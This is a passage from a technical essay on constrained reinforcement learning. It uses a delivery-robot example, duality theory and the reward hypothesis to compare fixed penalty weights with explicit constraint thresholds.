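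However, potentials can affect what happens during training. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with different estimates of how good each action is. A low potential for the square therefore works like a low initial estimate for entering it, which might delay the robot's first visit. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that how much the shaping helps depends on the initial estimates and the size of the task's own rewards.

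Confusing hints with penalties has practical consequences. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers and judged that 13 rewarded or penalized a driving habit rather than an outcome. One penalized lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 closely, and none discussed whether its hints changed the optimal policy. The case against fixed penalties concerns a more deliberate choice, penalizing the harm itself.

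### A car that pays for its collisions

OpenAI illustrated the problem in 2019 with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine before training. If the pay is high enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the fine rises during training until the car meets that rate.

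The full argument has five premises:

1. A designer can state an acceptable outcome more easily than a price for harm.
2. Nobody can check before training which penalty weight will produce that outcome.
3. Too small a weight leads to unsafe behaviour, and too large a weight stops the agent from learning.
4. A fixed weight takes no account of harm during training.
5. Lowering the weight relaxes the safety requirement, and nobody has to say so.

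OpenAI and Ray and colleagues made most of these arguments in 2019. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make the point about relaxing requirements in *Position*, where they argue that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable.

### Stating an outcome or a price

Experts have chosen some very poor collision penalties. Knox and colleagues used the reward functions of nine driving papers to compare a trip in which the car drives well and then crashes halfway with one in which it never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine functions gave the trip that ended in a crash a higher return. For the other two, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Even the stricter function favoured driving for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American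 aged 16 or 17.

The same calculation for OpenAI's car shows how such a mistake can happen. Suppose the car earns 10 for a full trip and 5 for half a trip, and the fine for a crash is 20. If a fraction q of its trips end in a crash halfway, it earns on average

10(1 − q) + (5 − 20)q = 10 − 25q.

Staying parked earns 0, so driving has the higher expected reward whenever the crash probability q is below 0.4. The penalty is twice the reward for a trip, but driving is still the better choice for a car that crashes on 39 trips in 100. The designer would need a penalty of about 100,000 to make parking the better choice at one crash in 10,000 trips.

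One of the nine papers concerned a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Some of the other low penalties may have been chosen to make training easier, since a heavy penalty can teach an agent that drives badly not to drive at all. But no designer who started from an acceptable crash rate would have arrived at these penalties. Regulators also tend to describe safety by outcomes. California requires developers of self-driving cars to report the distance driven per disengagement (when the car leaves autonomous mode or a safety driver takes over) and to file a report on every collision.

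However, some harms have a known price. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes driving rewards that calculate the penalty from the damage, or raise it with the speed of impact, which gives the designer a basis for choosing its size. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every effect of a trip in money. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which officials use to decide how much a small reduction in the risk of death is worth. On that valuation, if a trip is worth $20 and deaths are the only harm, the car should drive only if it kills fewer than one person in 580,000 trips. A designer who accepts the valuation doesn't need a separate threshold. Other effects are harder to price. Knox and colleagues point out that the penalties for breaking the law include fines, time in court and prison, with no obvious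 way to convert one into another.

A penalty is also better for soft preferences, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, and for quantities with no clear threshold. The delivery robot's electricity has a market price, and no particular amount per trip is unacceptable, so the operator can subtract the bill from the robot's earnings.

Thresholds can also be hard to choose. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, mention researchers who first had to train an unconstrained agent to learn the typical range of costs. Roy and colleagues instead use only indicator costs and state each threshold as a share of the agent's time, such as at most 1 percent on forbidden ground. The first premise is therefore convincing for harms that people already measure as rates, but weak for graded costs in arbitrary units.

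### What the right weight depends on

Suppose the delivery robot's operator sets no limit and subtracts w from the reward for each collision. The short route is then worth 10 − 0.2w and the long route 6. The two are equal at a critical weight of w = 20. The robot always takes the short route below this weight and the long route above it.

Say the operator chooses w = 30, which keeps the robot out of the square. Later the operator doubles all the delivery rewards, so the routes earn 20 and 12 before penalties. The critical weight rises to 40. At w = 30 the robot now crosses the square on every trip and has 0.2 collisions per trip, although nobody changed the penalty. In the constrained problem, d = 0.05 before and after the doubling, and the best feasible policy still takes the short route a quarter of the time. (The operator could have avoided the trouble by doubling the penalty too, because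 multiplying the whole reward by a positive number never changes the optimal policy.)

The critical weight also depends on the collision rate, which the robot has to learn. If the short route causes only 0.1 collisions per trip, the critical weight with the original rewards is 40 rather than 20. A designer who knew the environment completely could calculate the right weight, but otherwise has to train the agent and see what happens.

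Trained agents show the same dependence. In the experiments of *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, simulated robots with high returns needed larger penalty weights to satisfy the constraint, but those weights often led to very poor policies for robots with lower returns. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) trained an agent to spread its visits widely while avoiding holes. When the cost of a hole was smaller, the agent needed a larger weight to achieve similar results.

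Someone who thinks harm can be traded off against benefits can reply that the robot was right to change its route. If the deliveries really became twice as valuable, perhaps because they now contain urgent medicine, more risk may be justified, and a constraint would forbid it. The doubling counts against penalties only if the acceptable collision rate should not depend on what a delivery is worth. People who walk across the square would probably say it should not. And if a programmer rescaled the delivery rewards only to make training more stable, the extra collisions are clearly a mistake.

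Another reply is to keep a fixed weight but charge only for cost above the threshold. For the delivery robot, the operator would maximize

J_r − ρ · max(0, J_c − d).

With the original rewards, any ρ above 20 makes the best policy take the short route exactly a quarter of the time. An operator who chose ρ = 100 could double the rewards without changing the robot's behaviour. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such methods from their criticism because they keep the threshold in the problem, but practical difficulties remain. According to *CSPO* (2026), a finite weight gives exactly the constrained solution only if the penalty is of a certain kind, with a sharp corner at the threshold, and further conditions hold. Large weights can also make learning noisy and the agent too cautious. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) applied a fixed weight of 30 to excess cost when training a language model. Every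 response stayed in the safe region, even for prompts designed to trick the model into an unsafe answer, but many safe responses became much less helpful.

### How much tuning a penalty needs

Experiments by Achiam and colleagues in 2017 showed that a fixed penalty weight can be too small or too large. A simulated four-legged robot, or "ant", earned reward for running in a wide circle but incurred a cost whenever it left a safe region narrower than the circle. They trained it with fixed penalty weights of 1, 5 and 50. With a weight of 1, the ant maximized its reward but incurred enormous costs. With a weight of 5, it minimized cost but never learned to earn any reward. Their constrained algorithm, which recalculates the weight at each update, reached the intended trade-off by itself. These results show how narrow the useful range of weights can be, but they tested no weight between 1 and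 5, and one more run might have found a good one.

A short search is sometimes enough to find a penalty that works. *TherapyGym* (2026) trained therapy chatbots with safety penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. The rate of safety violations was 0.43 with no penalty and 0.13 with a penalty of 0.1, and at 0.1 the chatbots kept their gains in therapeutic skill. Penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 often pushed the total reward below zero early on and destabilized training.

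Finding suitable penalty weights becomes much harder with several requirements. Roy and colleagues trained a video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 percent of the time, staying off lava 99 percent of the time, and almost never running out of energy. They tried seven weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker requirement, all seven weights produced feasible policies, and many of these also did well at the task. When they added the lava requirement, 2 of the 49 combinations produced a good feasible policy. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a better search would help, but their result is still the strongest evidence from reinforcement learning that tuning becomes unmanageable as requirements multiply.

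Ramirez and colleagues provide newer evidence in a paper revised in 2026, but they tested supervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples and does not explore. In the first test, a neural network had to recognize handwritten digits with at most 50 percent of its connections active. They penalized the share of active connections and searched for the penalty's weight by bisection, repeatedly trying a value between one that was too low and one that was too high.

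| Run | Penalty weight | Active connections | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% |

Coming within one percentage point of the target took seven complete training runs. A constrained method can do this in one run, and in the paper's timing test a constrained run took less than 2 percent longer than a penalized one. But the target was an upper limit, and the second run already met it. The next five runs brought the network closer to the limit without measurably improving its training accuracy.

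In the second test, a simple classifier had to sort 400 points into two equally large classes while giving the first class an average predicted probability of at least 70 percent. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalty weights, from 0 to 100. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier, which set how fast the constrained method adjusts its own weight. Fifteen of the step sizes brought the probability to within one percentage point of the target, with an accuracy of 84 percent, but none of the penalty weights came that close. A weight of 1 gave a probability of 54 percent, which was too low. The next weight, 2.15, overshot the target at 75 percent and reduced accuracy to 74 percent.

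The multiplier settled at 1.83, between those two weights. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well have found a suitable penalty. They reply that a badly chosen penalty changes the problem being solved, rather than just making the solution worse, as a badly chosen step size does. The test supports only the narrower claim that results are less sensitive to the step size than to the penalty weight, at least in a small problem without exploration.

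Extra runs matter more when each one takes a long time or causes harm. The digit network trains in about eight minutes, so the whole search takes about an hour. But the delivery robot in the earlier example learns on real streets, and it had about ten collisions during the hundred trips it spent learning about the short route. If it started again for each of seven weights, it would have about seventy collisions. An operator can avoid most of them by tuning in a simulator or reusing the data from the first run, but a weight tuned in a simulator is right only if the simulator has the right collision rates.

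Constraints don't always prevent an agent from giving up on its task, either. When Roy and colleagues imposed five constraints at once, their agent satisfied all of them but completely failed to reach the goal. It succeeded only after they added another constraint requiring it to reach the goal in 99 percent of episodes.

Roy and colleagues note another problem with penalties: if an agent keeps receiving them and can influence how long an episode lasts, it may try to end the episode as soon as possible. If a car is penalized for every second it drives near pedestrians, and a crash ends the episode, crashing quickly may minimize its total penalty. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* describes a related problem in a method that enforces constraints through a termination probability δ. A violation raises δ, which scales down the reward, including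 any penalties in it. A robot penalized for using too much power can therefore reduce that penalty by violating a constraint. To avoid this, the paper replaces each penalty with a bounded reward for good behaviour.

### Harm while the agent is learning

With w = 30 and the original rewards, the delivery robot ends up taking the long route, but it may cross the square many times before it learns that the collision penalties outweigh the time saved.

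The best penalty weight for a trained agent can also be wrong for one that is still learning. Knox and colleagues explain that a realistic collision penalty may correctly teach a car that it does not yet drive well enough, so it stops driving and never improves. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The penalty is then smallest when the car drives worst, which is reasonable only where crashes do no harm.

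Many constrained algorithms have the same weakness. They usually start the multiplier at zero and raise it only after the agent exceeds the threshold, so at first their agents are less cautious than an agent with any fixed penalty. When Achiam and colleagues started a multiplier at 1,000 in their simplest environments, the agents satisfied the constraint, but their returns could fall substantially. The objection about training is therefore a reason to prefer algorithms that control cost at every update, rather than constraints in general.

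### Relaxing a requirement without saying so

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalties weaken accountability, because lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a constraint threshold visibly changes the problem. A developer may start by requiring that a language model never produce an unsafe response, then lower the penalty weight for a modest gain in helpfulness and end up with a model that produces a few. Anyone can still count the unsafe responses, but there is no stated limit to compare the count with.

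Such decisions can easily go unreported in published research. Knox and colleagues asked how the driving rewards they reviewed were designed. Researchers from eight papers described their process, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car behaved satisfactorily. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully described the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step.

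However, an operator can be accountable without using constraints in training. A city could test delivery robots against a limit of one collision in 500 trips and leave the training method to the operator. The operator might then tune a penalty until the robot passed. A threshold hidden in a company's code is no more public than a penalty weight. Designers can also tune a threshold as they would a weight, raising it to help an agent learn.

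A smaller advantage of a constraint is that engineers train the agent with the same number that appears in the requirement. An engineer who changes d from 0.002 to 0.05 can see that the robot may now have 25 times as many collisions. With a penalty weight, an engineer can't tell the effect of a change from its size. After the delivery rewards have doubled, lowering the weight from 41 to 39 takes the robot from no collisions to one in every five trips.

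## Whether a weighted reward can replace a constraint

No penalty weight makes the delivery robot settle at the one collision in twenty trips that its operator permits, so better tuning would not help. Under mild conditions, every constrained Markov decision process has a weight from which one can calculate the best feasible return exactly, by solving an ordinary problem with the weighted cost subtracted from the reward. This well-known theorem gives the value of the best policy, but a learning agent has to find the policy itself.

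### Visit frequencies and the linear program

The expected return depends on a policy in a complicated way, because an early action affects which states the agent reaches later. The relation becomes simple if one describes a policy by how often the agent takes each action in each state. For a given distribution μ over starting states, the occupancy measure of a policy is

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

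This is the discounted frequency in Altman's linear program, scaled by 1 − γ so that all the frequencies add up to 1. The weighted sums for return and cost are then:

(1 − γ) J_r = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) and (1 − γ) J_c = Σ x(s, a) c(s, a).

Not every table of frequencies is possible, because an agent can be in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there. For every state s, the frequencies must therefore satisfy

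Σ_a x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′, a′} x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′),

and none can be negative. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows that these conditions are also sufficient. Any table that meets them belongs to the policy that picks action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σ_a x(s, a). An agent therefore gains nothing in this problem by remembering the past, since a memoryless policy that may act at random can produce the same frequencies.

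The constrained problem is to maximize Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) subject to these conditions and to Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) d. The objective and all the constraints are linear in x. The possible tables form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear objective reaches its maximum at some corner, which is why an ordinary Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy. The cost limit cuts through the polytope and creates new corners partway along its edges, where the policy is a mixture. For the delivery robot, the polytope is the line from "always long" to "always short", and a limit of 0.05 cuts it a quarter of the way along.

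### The Lagrangian and the absence of a duality gap

The Lagrangian combines the return and the constraint in one formula, with a multiplier λ ≥ 0 as the weight on the cost:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d).

If λ is fixed, λd is a constant, so maximizing L over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. This is the fixed penalty of the previous section. D(λ) denotes this maximum of L.

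D(λ) can never be lower than the best feasible return. A feasible policy has J_c − d ≤ 0, so the second term of L adds something to its return or leaves it unchanged. Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on what a feasible policy can earn, and the dual problem is to find the λ with the lowest bound. For the delivery robot,

D(λ) = max(10 − 0.2λ, 6) + 0.05λ.

This equals 10 − 0.15λ when λ is below 20 and 6 + 0.05λ when λ is above 20, so its minimum is 7, at λ = 20. The best feasible policy also has a return of 7, so the difference between the two values, called the duality gap, is zero.

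Paternain and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this holds in general if some policy keeps its cost strictly below the threshold. Their proof uses the best achievable return as a function of the threshold, P(d). For the delivery robot, P(d) = 6 + 20d up to d = 0.2, and P(d) = 10 after that. The gap vanishes if P is concave, meaning that a straight line between two points of its graph never rises above the graph. P is concave because an agent can choose between policies at random. It can toss a coin at the start of each episode to decide whether to follow the best policy for one threshold or for another. Its average return and average cost are then halfway between those of the two policies, so the best policy for the threshold halfway between the two has at least as high a return.

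The multiplier is also the slope of P. At λ = 20, permitting 0.01 more collisions per trip raises the robot's return by 0.2. An operator who started from a threshold therefore learns what it costs to avoid one more collision and can compare that cost with other uses of the money.

### Why the right weight is not enough

Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the inference that finding the multiplier makes the constraint unnecessary. For the delivery robot, the inference would be that once λ = 20 is known, the robot could train on the reward minus 20 per collision, with no threshold. The robot behaves as follows under each weight.

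| Penalty weight | Best policy for the penalized reward | Return | Collisions per trip | With a limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Always the short route | 10 | 0.2 | Infeasible |
| Exactly 20 | Every mixture is equally good | 6 to 10 | 0 to 0.2 | Feasible only up to a quarter short trips |
| Above 20 | Always the long route | 6 | 0 | Feasible, but leaves the allowance unused |

At a weight of 20, a robot that takes the short route with probability p has a penalized return of (6 + 4p) − 20 × 0.2p, which is 6 for every p. The best feasible policy, with p = 0.25, therefore maximizes the penalized return, but so does the policy that crosses the square on every trip. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) states the general result that every solution of the constrained problem maximizes the Lagrangian at the optimal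 multiplier, but other policies may maximize it too. The weight identifies the solution only if there is a single maximizer.

A small error in the robot's estimate of the collision rate on the short route also breaks the tie. If the robot estimates the rate at 0.199 instead of 0.2, it values a short trip at 6.02 and always crosses the square. If it estimates 0.201, it values the trip at 5.98 and never crosses.

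An advocate of penalties could accept all this and choose a weight of 25. The robot then takes the long route, stays within the limit and earns 6 instead of 7. The operator also avoids having to justify a robot that chooses at random whether to cross a busy square. Szepesvári agrees that random choice is often "too hard to sell" because it raises questions of accountability and explanation, and gives autonomous driving as an example. Suppose, then, that the operator insists on one fixed route.

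Suppose there is also a middle route that earns 6.5 and causes 0.05 collisions per trip. It meets the limit exactly and earns more than the long route, so it is the best feasible deterministic choice. With a penalty of w per collision, it is worth 6.5 − 0.05w, which exceeds the long route's 6 only if w is below 10 and the short route's 10 − 0.2w only if w is above about 23.3. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a robot trained with a fixed penalty never takes the middle route.

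This happens because the middle route lies below the straight line between the other two. A mixture of the short and long routes with the same 0.05 collisions earns 7. If the middle route earned 7.5 instead, it would lie above the line, and any weight between about 16.7 and 30 would make the robot take it. A fixed weight can therefore reproduce a constraint exactly when a good deterministic policy has a cost equal to the threshold. In a large problem with many such policies, the gaps between achievable cost levels may be so small that the loss from using a fixed weight hardly matters. The difficulty is greatest when the agent has only a few, very different ways to do its task.

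The example rules out a weighted sum of the given reward and cost, but not every reward. For example, the operator could add 2 to the reward for taking the middle route and set the collision penalty to 25. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that any deterministic policy whose choices depend only on the current state is optimal under some reward. However, the designer can write such a reward only if they already know which policy they want. The previous section's penalty on excess cost also works here, since any weight above about 23.3 on J_c − d makes the middle route the best single choice. But that penalty applies to the average over many trips, and no per-collision penalty is equivalent to it.

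If policies must be deterministic, finding a feasible one can be NP-hard, as McMahan notes. Szepesvári explains why, using the problem of finding a tour that visits every point of a network exactly once. An agent moves along the network and receives a reward of 1 each time it leaves its starting point. With N points and a discount factor of one half, a deterministic policy that completes such a tour has a return of 1/(1 − (1/2)^N), and no other deterministic policy has exactly that return. Two constraints, an upper and a lower bound on the return, can require this value. An efficient test of feasibility would therefore solve the tour problem, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

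The distinction between deterministic and random policies can matter less in continuous problems. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, the duality gap is zero even among deterministic policies. Intuitively, variation in a continuous state can replace the coin flip. A robot that weighs its parcels very precisely could take the short route for one narrow band of weights in every four. This rule is deterministic, yet it gives p close to 0.25.

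### Two problems in which the best policy must be random

The delivery robot makes one decision per trip, while Szepesvári's example has two states, left and right. It replaces the cost with a safety score that must not be negative on average. The agent starts on the left with probability β. From there it can stay, for a reward and a safety score of 0, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a safety score of −1. If it starts on the right, it can only stay, for a reward and a safety score of 1. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts.

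Let p be the probability of staying when on the left. The expected reward is β(1 − p) + (1 − β), and the expected safety score is −β(1 − p) + (1 − β). The constraint therefore requires

p ≥ (2β − 1)/β.

Reward falls as p rises, so for β above one half the best policy sets p equal to this bound. An agent that starts on the left 60 percent of the time should stay there with probability 1/3, and one that starts there 80 percent of the time should stay with probability 3/4.

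In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy can be optimal for every starting distribution. Here, the best action on the left depends on how often the agent starts on the right, because starts on the right leave slack in the safety constraint that moves from the left can use. A weighted reward cannot reflect this dependence. Moving from the left is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0, so the two tie at λ = 1, which is the optimal multiplier for every β between 0.5 and 1. For example, the multiplier is the same at β = 0.6 and β = 0.8, although the best policy differs.

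A deterministic policy can also earn much less than a randomized one. At β = 0.51, the best randomized policy earns 0.98 on average, but the only feasible deterministic policy never moves and earns 0.49.

The constraint's dependence on starting points is a mathematical strength, but it calls for caution when the constraint protects people. If half the delivery robot's trips went to an address with no busy square, the same average limit would let it cross the square twice as often on the remaining trips. People in the square would face more risk because other people faced none. To prevent this, the operator has to set a separate limit for the square.

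Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use a monitoring task with three places, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 the agent must go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2, and otherwise as much time as possible in R0. An agent that chooses between its two available actions with equal probability spends a third of its time in each place, which is optimal.

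A weighted reward replaces the two requirements with weights λ1 and λ2, so that each step in R0 earns 1, each step in R1 earns λ1 and each step in R2 earns λ2. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to R0 as often as it can, which is half the time, so it cannot spend a third of its time in each of R1 and R2. If λ1 is above 1 and larger than λ2, the agent stays in R1 forever, and if λ2 is above 1 and larger than λ1, it stays in R2. The right policy is among the best only when λ1 = λ2 = 1. Every step then earns 1, so all policies tie, including staying in R1 forever, and the reward gives the agent no information about its task.

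Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that this is not contrived. Since the weighted problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, it must have a tie between optimal policies whenever every solution of the constrained problem is random. The conclusion depends on the agent having no memory. An agent that could remember its last few steps could cycle through R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2 and meet both requirements without choosing at random. The remedy Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose also gives the agent extra information, because the policy takes as input multipliers that keep changing while it runs.

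### Other goals with the same difficulty

Constrained problems belong to a wider class in which the goal is to minimise a convex function of the occupancy measure. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) study this class in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*. It also includes imitating how often an expert visits each state, and exploring as evenly as possible. They prove that for some of these goals no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies. For example, an agent exploring evenly with one state and two actions should take each action half the time. A reward that favours one action makes the agent always take that action, and a reward that favours neither makes every mix of the two equally good.

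The title of their paper is still fair, because rewards are enough if they can change during training. Their method alternates between computing a new reward from the agent's behaviour so far and using any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to improve the policy for that reward. The average of the resulting policies converges to a solution of the original problem. In the delivery example, the weight could move back and forth between 19 and 21 so that the robot takes the short route in a quarter of the rounds. No single round produces the right policy, but the robot has the right collision rate if it picks a round at random before each trip and follows that round's policy. An operator who keeps only the last round's policy loses this guarantee.

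### A failure caused by the shape of the trade-off

Ramirez and colleagues use a different example to argue against fixed penalties. The problem is to choose a number x between 0 and π/2 that makes cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. With ε = 0.5, the solution is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.866.

The penalized version minimizes cos x + c sin x. For every c below 1, the best choice is x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. For every c above 1, it is x = 0, where sin x is 0 and cos x is as large as it can be. The example matches the delivery robot up to this point, but differs at c = 1. There the two ends tie with a value of 1, while the solution at 30 degrees has a value of about 1.37, so it is not part of the tie. Setting c to the Lagrange multiplier at the solution, about 0.58, doesn't help either, because 30 degrees is then the worst choice in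 the whole range.

The reason is the shape of the trade-off curve, which plots the lowest possible cos x against each value of sin x. Here it is a quarter circle that bulges away from the corner where both quantities are small. Minimizing a weighted sum can reach only points where the curve meets its convex envelope, the highest convex curve that never rises above it. Here the envelope is the straight line between the ends of the quarter circle, so a weighted sum can reach only those two ends. The problem also has a duality gap, since the best lower bound from the Lagrangian is 0.5 and the true minimum is 0.866.

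Choosing x at random would fix this. If x were 0 or π/2 with equal probability, the expected values of sin x and cos x would both be 0.5. The limit would hold on average, 0.5 would be a better result than 0.866, and the gap would disappear. In a constrained Markov decision process that allows all random policies, mixing fills in every dent in the trade-off curve, so the only remaining failure is the tie. Because the operator had forbidden mixing, the middle route failed for the same reason as the choice of 30 degrees.

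The example fits supervised learning, where an engineer normally wants one network rather than a random choice between two. It can also apply to reinforcement learning if the agent's policy has a restricted form. For example, a car whose policy outputs one steering angle plus a little noise cannot choose randomly between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right. The curve for such policies may have dents even though the curve for all policies has none. Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking for dents near the threshold would require solving the constrained problem first.

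When the problem is convex, the constrained solution also minimizes the objective plus a fixed penalty with the right weight. If the objective is strictly convex, it is the only minimizer. The designer's only difficulty is then tuning the weight.

### The reward hypothesis

Whether rewards can replace constraints is part of a larger dispute over whether rewards can express every goal. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If this holds without exception, a constraint is at most a convenient way to specify a reward.

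Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what it assumes. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, including gambles between histories. The ranking must satisfy the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed for rational choice under risk:

- Completeness: of any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
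- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, a gamble between A and some third option C is at least as good as the same gamble between B and C, and the reverse also holds.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom about time. It requires that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step. They prove that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if it can be reproduced by a reward that depends only on the latest step and a discount factor that may vary from step to step.

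A ranking by threshold violates independence. Suppose the operator ranks every feasible policy above every infeasible one, and feasible policies by return. Let A be the constrained optimum and B the long route. Both are feasible and A has the higher return, so A ranks above B. Let C be a policy that takes the short route on 40 percent of trips, which gives 0.08 collisions and a return of 7.6.

| Policy | Return | Collisions per trip | Within the limit of 0.05? |
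|---|---|---|---|
| A, the constrained optimum | 7 | 0.05 | Yes |
| B, the long route | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Half A, half C | 7.3 | 0.065 | No |
| Half B, half C | 6.8 | 0.04 | Yes |

The ranking of A and B reverses when each is mixed half and half with C. A already uses the full collision allowance, so mixing in C puts it over the limit, while B uses none of the allowance and its mixture stays within the limit. Maximizing expected reward cannot produce this reversal. The expected reward of a half-and-half mixture is the average of the expected rewards of its parts, so mixing C equally into A and B cannot change which has the higher expected reward.

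The violation also occurs when mixing makes an infeasible option feasible. In an example by Bowling and colleagues, an infeasible option mixed with a very safe one beats a mixture that contains an option previously ranked above it. Continuity also fails for the delivery robot. The long route ranks between A and always taking the short route. But giving the short route even a tiny extra probability pushes A over the limit and below the long route, so no gamble between A and the short route makes the operator indifferent to the long route.

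Skalse and Abate reach a similar result without the axioms. They keep the states, actions and discount factor unchanged, and show that a single reward can rank all policies in the same order as a rule that combines several rewards only if that rule amounts to a fixed weighted sum. They then consider a rule that ranks policies below a safety threshold by safety and policies above it by task reward. No single reward reproduces this order except in trivial cases, such as when every policy is safe enough or none is.

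Their standard is demanding because the reward has to rank bad policies correctly as well as identify the best one. They argue that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training does find. This is a good reason to care about more than the best policy, but it doesn't show that every pair of policies matters. An engineer might accept a reward that misranks only policies the agent never comes near.

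### Weak rewards or irrational thresholds

One response is that rewards cannot express every goal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) gives the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget. Its best policy may be to forage only half the time, but no reward can make that the only optimal policy. Szepesvári also concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for anyone who starts from a problem with constraints. Other kinds of goal can also be hard to express as rewards. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) starts from the observation that the usual kind of reward cannot express some tasks, and ranks 17 ways of specifying an objective by what they can express.

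Skalse and Abate's example, "you should always be able to return to the start", is close to the definition of safety as the possibility of return. This instruction concerns what the agent could do, while an ordinary reward depends on what the agent does. A designer who knows the environment can list the states from which the agent cannot return and penalize them, but no single reward does this correctly in every environment. Designers usually use reinforcement learning because they do not know the environment in advance.

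The opposite response is that the axioms are right and hard thresholds are irrational. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend independence with the example of a coin already tossed but not yet revealed. If it landed heads, the result is C whatever one chooses. If it landed tails, one gets whichever of A or B one chose. The choice matters only if the coin landed tails, so anyone who prefers A to B should choose A.

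This argument has some force for the robot. Suppose a contractor runs the robot under policy C on half of all days, and the operator chooses A or B for the rest. The limit permits A if only the operator's days count, but if the contractor's days count too, only B keeps the average within the limit. The return on the operator's days would then fall by a seventh because of trips the operator can't influence. An operator who thinks every collision is equally bad has no reason to accept this, because A adds the same number of collisions to the operator's days whether or not the contractor's days count.

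But somebody who cares about the total number of collisions in the square could reply that the contractor's collisions really happen, on other days, and may make further ones harder to accept. If the square's users would tolerate 50 collisions a year but not 80, the harm from one more depends on how many there have already been. This preference is compatible with independence because it concerns the collisions that actually happen, not their average number. However, it requires a penalty that depends on the running total, which the agent would have to track.

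A limit on the expected number of collisions is harder to defend as an account of what is good. If the limit is 0.05 per trip, a policy with 0.0501 collisions and a return of 100 ranks below one with 0.05 collisions and a return of 1, and few people would endorse that ranking if the choice were theirs. The limit looks more reasonable as a rule that a regulator imposes on an operator. The axioms describe the preferences of a single decision-maker, but a rule can be useful to two parties who disagree about the value of a delivery, as long as both can check whether the operator has followed the rule.

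Such a rule still needs protection against the reversals. If the limit applies to a company's overall average, a firm whose robots have 0.08 collisions per trip can comply by merging with an equally large firm whose robots have none. The merged company averages 0.04 collisions per trip, although nothing has changed in the square. A regulator can prevent this by applying the limit to each fleet or each square, and choosing that unit before anyone computes the average.

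## Penalties that depend on the cost already incurred

A fixed penalty is the same for the delivery robot's first collision of the day as for its fifth. A penalty that depends on the cost the agent has already incurred can work better. The agent then has a budget, and it receives no penalty for costs within the budget and a large penalty for any cost beyond it. It still maximizes a single reward, but several of the objections to a fixed weight no longer apply.

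### A budget of two collisions

The policy needs the remaining budget as an input. Adding such information to the state is called state augmentation. The agent doesn't have to learn how the budget changes, because it falls by the cost of each step. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process with a larger state, which ordinary learning algorithms can handle.

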